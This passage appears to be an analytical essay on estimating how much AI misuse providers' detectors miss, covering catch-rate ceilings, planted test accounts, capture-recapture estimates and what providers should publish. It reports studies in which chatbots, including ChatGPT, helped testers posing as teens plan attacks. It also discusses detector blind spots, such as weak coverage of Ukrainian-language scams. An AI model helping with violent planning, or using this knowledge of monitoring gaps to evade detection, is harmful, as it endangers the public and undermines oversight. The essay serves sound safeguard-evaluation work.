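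However, some confirmed misses may not be real ones. The platform may have changed its rules after the first decision, or a reviewer may have removed a harmless post by mistake. If a share δ of the confirmations is false, the ceiling becomes

T / (T + (1 − δ) × C).

In the example, a claim of 95 percent could be true only if more than 62 percent of the confirmations were false. Publishing this break-even value lets readers judge whether that many false confirmations are plausible.

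Agarwal and colleagues also exclude corrections that depend on new evidence, which would exclude many of the reports an AI provider receives. If the police tell a provider that a customer's polite emails to suppliers were part of a fraud, the classifier may still have labelled the emails correctly given the information it had. The provider nonetheless failed to stop the fraudster, so it should count such cases, but separately from those that a better classifier would have caught.

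The ceiling is also wrong if T leaves out some removals. For example, a provider's misuse team may ban 100,000 scammers and confirm that it missed 20,000, which gives a ceiling of 83 percent. If the payments team separately closed the accounts of another 300,000 scammers, the correct ceiling is 400,000 / 420,000, or 95 percent. A provider has to count removals by every team and system that acts against the same kind of misuse.

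The paper is purely theoretical, so it does not show how low the ceiling would be for any real platform.

### Why few reports do not mean a high catch rate

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Even if all of those bans were correct, outsiders would have to identify more than 600,000 missed accounts to disprove a catch rate of 95 percent. If they identified 1,000, they could conclude only that the catch rate was at most 99.99 percent, whether Anthropic had missed just those 1,000 accounts or 100 million more.

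The ceiling can be more informative when it is calculated for a single kind of misuse. If 10,000 of the bans were for scams and outsiders had identified 2,000 scammers whom Anthropic missed, the ceiling for scams would be 83 percent. Those 2,000 would barely lower the combined ceiling, which includes millions of bans for other reasons.

AI providers get few reports partly because most outsiders can't see the misuse. Some groups see more of it than others:

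- **Victims** rarely know which model wrote a scam message, but if banks collected these messages, a provider could search its stored conversations for matching text.
- **Police** may find conversations with a chatbot on a suspect's phone or computer.
- **Security firms** investigate break-ins and analyze malware, which may contain prompts or API keys. After a tip from an industry partner, OpenAI (2025) banned accounts potentially linked to North Korean hackers, who had researched phishing, malware and cryptocurrency targets.
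- **Other AI providers** may have banned the same people. OpenAI notes that attackers may use different models at different points in their work, so one company's bans can be evidence of another's misses.

Independent researchers could report failures too, but some have faced obstacles. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) warned in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies' terms of service and enforcement made some researchers fear suspension or legal action for testing models in good faith. Third parties also often have no way to report a jailbreak to the developer, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. A provider that opened a reporting channel would probably confirm more misses, which would lower its ceiling even if its detectors stayed the same.

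### How a planted test works

A provider could avoid relying on outsiders by planting misuse of its own. A test of this kind might go as follows:

1. Experts write scenarios for one kind of misuse. They base them on real cases and vary the language, the attacker's skill and the number of requests.
2. Testers open accounts as ordinary customers would, with separate payment methods, devices and internet connections. They mix the harmful requests with harmless ones.
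3. The provider tells only a few people which accounts are tests, so its reviewers and investigators treat them like any others.
4. For each account, the provider records the first flag, the ban and every harmful answer the model gave before the ban.
5. After a ban, the tester opens another account, and the provider records whether its systems connect the two.

The provider has to actually close the accounts, because the test partly measures how quickly it bans them. Clymer and colleagues have a different purpose, and leave their testers' accounts open because testers who keep losing accounts have less time to look for jailbreaks.

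Planted tests require some precautions. Testers should attack only computers that they have permission to attack, and somebody who knows about the test has to step in before a reviewer calls the police. Testers can't upload images of child abuse, but the provider could add fingerprints of harmless pictures to its database and check whether uploads of those pictures set off an alert.

The result depends on what counts as a catch. Suppose testers plan 100 scams, and the provider flags 70 of the accounts and bans 55, 25 of them before the model has written the scam messages. The catch rate is 70 percent if a flag counts, 55 percent if only a ban counts, and 25 percent if the ban must come before the messages are written.

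### How many tests are enough?

For a catch rate r and n independent tests, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n).

This approximation fails for very small samples and for rates near 0 or 100 percent, so the table uses an exact method.

| Planted tests | 95% range if the provider catches 60% of them | 95% range if it catches all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36–81% | 83–100% |
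| 100 | 50–70% | 96–100% |
| 400 | 55–65% | 99–100% |

A hundred planted tests can be as informative as a very large random sample, because every test is a case of misuse, while few items in a random sample are. This advantage grows as misuse becomes rarer.

These ranges assume that the tests are independent. If five testers run 20 accounts each and each tester uses the same tricks on all 20, the provider may catch all of one tester's accounts and none of another's. The 100 tests would then provide little more information than five.

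### Planted tests in health insurance and banking

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, regularly plants fake applications. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) describes 20 invented people who applied for subsidized health insurance for 2025. The federal marketplace approved 19 of them, and GAO dropped the other application when an insurance broker stopped responding. The marketplace later canceled one person's coverage because of missing citizenship documents, but the other 18 still had coverage in September 2025, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month.

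By then, the marketplace had caught one of 19 fake applicants, or 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.1 to 26 percent. GAO warns that its results cannot be generalized to everyone who enrolls, because it did not choose its scenarios to match the real mix of applicants. But the test, though small, is strong evidence that someone who imitates those scenarios will usually get through.

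The test also showed how the checks failed. In one of four earlier applications, the marketplace said it had confirmed the applicant's income from documents that GAO had never sent. Complaints would be unlikely to expose a mistake like this, because a fictitious applicant can't complain and the criminal who invented the applicant has no reason to. The agency that runs the marketplace received about 275,000 complaints between January and August 2024, but those were from people who had been enrolled or moved to another plan without their consent.

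Britain's Financial Conduct Authority tested whether financial firms' screening systems recognize people and organizations under sanctions. Its *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that 90 percent of the alerts in the tests identified the right party when the name matched the sanctions list exactly, and 75 percent did when the spelling differed slightly.

Taken literally, these percentages are closer to precision than to a catch rate, because they exclude names that raised no alert. If the FCA entered 100 names and a system raised 80 alerts, 72 of them correct, 90 percent of the alerts would be right but the system would have recognized only 72 percent of the names. Some names did fail to raise an alert, for example because they were too long for the system or because an honorific lowered the match score below the threshold.

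Most firms could not have learned from real cases how well their screening worked. Among the firms that used automated or repeated screening, 95 percent had found no true match among their clients since 2022. They may have had no matching clients, or they may have missed them all. An AI provider has the same problem with rare misuse such as weapons development, where a year without a confirmed case is weak evidence that its detectors work.

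### Planted tests of chatbots

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN ran a similar test on ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and acted out 18 scenarios, including planning school shootings and bombings. Eight of the ten were willing to help, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time.

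A reporter for Mother Jones (2026) asked ChatGPT which rifle to choose and mentioned earlier school massacres, but never explicitly stated a plan to kill anyone. ChatGPT gave encouragement and tactical ideas before it eventually stopped cooperating.

These tests are evidence about what the models answer, but not about how often the companies detect the people asking. An outsider can see a refusal or a ban but not an internal flag, a review or a decision to keep watching. Only the provider can supply records of those internal steps, so a full planted test requires its cooperation.

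A simple refusal rate may hide answers that contain both a refusal and substantial practical help, so *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) recommends that providers check for them. It also warns that classifiers trained on openly harmful language may miss requests that sound technically neutral, such as one to design the infrastructure for a surveillance system. A planted test that used only obvious requests would overstate the catch rate for neutrally worded ones.

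*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* calls for regular independent audits with enough access and large enough samples. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, takes a similar view. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop.
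2. Describe the planned safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with third parties either collecting or assessing it.
4. Plan to repeat the assessment regularly.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

Planted tests would fit the third and fourth steps. The AI Security Institute distinguishes between safeguards that stop a user from getting harmful answers and those that keep an attacker from having access at all. A planted test run through ordinary accounts measures both together. The first step also matters, because a 60 percent catch rate may be good enough against fake reviews but far too low against weapons development.

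### How testers differ from real attackers

Testers can be more or less capable than the people they imitate. Clymer and colleagues assume that their testers are more capable on average than individual novices, so the tests should underestimate how well the safeguards work against novices. Professional hackers and governments may be more capable than any tester. They can also use stolen API keys and forged passports, which hired testers can't legally use.

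Testers may share the provider's blind spots too. If they base every scenario on cases the provider has caught, they will mostly test for misuse its detectors can already recognize. Scenarios from victims, police and security firms would help, as would testers who know nothing about how the detectors work.

Even realistic tests don't give an overall catch rate unless the provider knows how common each kind of attacker is. Suppose a provider catches 90 percent of the tests that imitate novices and 20 percent of those that imitate professionals. Its overall catch rate is 83 percent if 90 percent of real attackers are novices, but 55 percent if only half are. Since nobody knows the real mix, the provider should publish the two results separately.

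### What two overlapping detectors can show

Suppose one detector finds 1,000 cases of misuse and another, working separately on the same traffic, finds 200, including 100 that the first also found. The first detector therefore found half of the second's cases. If it also found half of all other cases, the total is 2,000.

In general,

estimated total = A × B / M,

where A and B are the numbers that each detector found and M is the number that both found. The two detectors together found 1,000 + 200 − 100 = 1,100 cases, so their combined catch rate would be 55 percent.

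Ecologists call this method capture–recapture and use it to estimate animal populations. For example, they mark and release some fish, then later count how many fish in a second catch have marks. In 1949, the statisticians C. Chandra Sekar and W. Edwards Deming used the same idea to estimate how many births and deaths official records had missed.

Chance alone creates some uncertainty. When one detector finds 200 cases and the other also found 100 of them, the 95 percent range for the total is about 1,750 to 2,330. If the detectors had found a tenth as many cases (100, 20 and 10), the estimate would be 200, with a range of about 140 to 370.

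The greater problem is that two detectors tend to find the same easy cases. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 easy cases and 4,000 hard ones.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real number | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| First detector finds | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Second detector finds | 500 | 40 | 540 |
| Both find | 400 | 2 | 402 |
| Estimated total | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,343 |

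The detectors work independently within each group, so each group's estimate is correct. But a provider that can't tell easy cases from hard ones and uses the last column will estimate a total of 1,343. Together, the detectors found 1,138 cases, so their catch rate will appear to be 85 percent when it is really 23 percent.

More data won't reveal the mistake. The counts in the first example (1,000, 200 and 100) would be the same if another 8,000 cases existed that neither detector could recognize. The true catch rate would then be 11 percent instead of 55 percent.

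For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues reject the method. They considered using it to count wrongful removals, with an expert audit and users' appeals as the two sources. Obviously wrong removals are more likely both to fail the audit and to be appealed, and other mistakes vary greatly in how likely anyone is to notice them. They call the resulting estimate "unstable to the point of uselessness". The argument applies at least as strongly to missed AI misuse, because a provider often trains its detectors on the same examples.

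Detectors can also overlap too little. If one mainly catches misuse in English and the other in Russian, they will have few cases in common, and the estimated total will be too high. The overlap is also meaningless if the first detector's bans prevent the second from seeing the same accounts, so a provider would have to run both on the same recorded traffic.

Still, the overlap estimate can serve as a ceiling. In the first example, the second detector found 100 cases that the first had missed. If these are confirmed misses, the first detector caught at most 91 percent of cases (1,000 / 1,100). The overlap gives an estimate of 50 percent. If the provider has good reason to think that both detectors favor the same easy cases, the true rate is probably below 50 percent, a much tighter limit than 91 percent.

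The method works best with sources that have little in common, such as two companies' investigations. Suppose one provider identifies 40 operations that also used a competitor's model, and the competitor had already banned 24 of them. That suggests the competitor catches about 60 percent of such operations, with a range of 43 to 75 percent. The competitor would have to check its records before acting on the list, or it would count bans that the tip caused. Both companies may find careless operators more easily, so this estimate is probably somewhat high.

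### What a published catch rate has to include

Agarwal and colleagues list what a platform must publish before outsiders can check its figures. Adapted to an AI provider and extended to cover planted tests, the minimum would be:

- the kind of misuse, the product, the languages, the period and the unit counted;
- what counts as a catch, such as a blocked answer or a ban, and how soon it must happen;
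- the number of catches by all systems and teams, and how many the provider later reversed;
- the number of confirmed misses from the same period, and how many of these may be false;
- the method behind the catch rate, with the number of cases sampled or planted and the margin of error;
- the traffic that the figure leaves out, such as conversations that the provider doesn't store;
- a target that the provider set in advance.

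The provider should count a miss in the period when the misuse happened, even if somebody reports it a year later. The ceiling for that period can therefore fall for some time after it is first published.

For example, a provider might report that it banned 8,000 accounts for scams on its consumer app in six months, later confirmed 500 others that outsiders had reported, and banned 90 of 200 planted scammers within a week. Outsiders could calculate that the overall catch rate was at most 94 percent, too low to meet a 95 percent target, and that the rate for scammers like the testers was 38 to 52 percent. The gap between the two results would show how few of the misses outsiders had reported.

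EU law already requires platforms to publish recall and explain their method, but not to set a target in advance. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform can't fall short if it has no target. They concede that a company would have a reason to choose a target so low that it could hardly fail, so they would require it to publish the target its managers use and explain any change.

### Why providers may prefer not to publish

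The first company to publish an honest catch rate may look worse than competitors that publish only ban counts. Readers could easily take "we caught 40 percent of scammers" as an admission of failure and "we banned 11 million accounts" as a success, even though the second company could be catching a much smaller share of them.

Publishing could also create legal and commercial problems. According to AI Frontiers, an alleged jailbreak for a narrow range of cyber tasks led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. A company that has seen this may hesitate to publish a list of its own failures.

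Publishing detailed catch rates also raises a legitimate security concern. If a provider revealed that it catches 70 percent of scammers who write in English and 10 percent of those who write in Ukrainian, scammers would know to use Ukrainian. A low published rate could also encourage novices who had assumed that the provider catches almost everyone. The provider could reduce these risks by fixing the worst weaknesses first, then publishing results for broad categories and giving the details only to an auditor. The AI Security Institute similarly suggests that third parties review a developer's case for its safeguards, and that the developer could publish a redacted version.

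A company that measures itself can also choose methods that make a problem hard to find. It can run fewer tests, which widens the margin of error, or choose easier scenarios. It can lower its count of confirmed misses by rejecting more reports, as Meta did when it turned down most valid reports about scammers. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want somebody outside the company to make these choices in advance, and say any fall in confirmed reports needs an explanation.

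An outside body could solve part of this problem by running the same planted tests on every provider and publishing the results together, so that no company would suffer for going first. The FCA published its screening results for all the tested firms combined, without naming any. Withholding names makes it easier for firms to cooperate, but customers can't tell which ones did badly.
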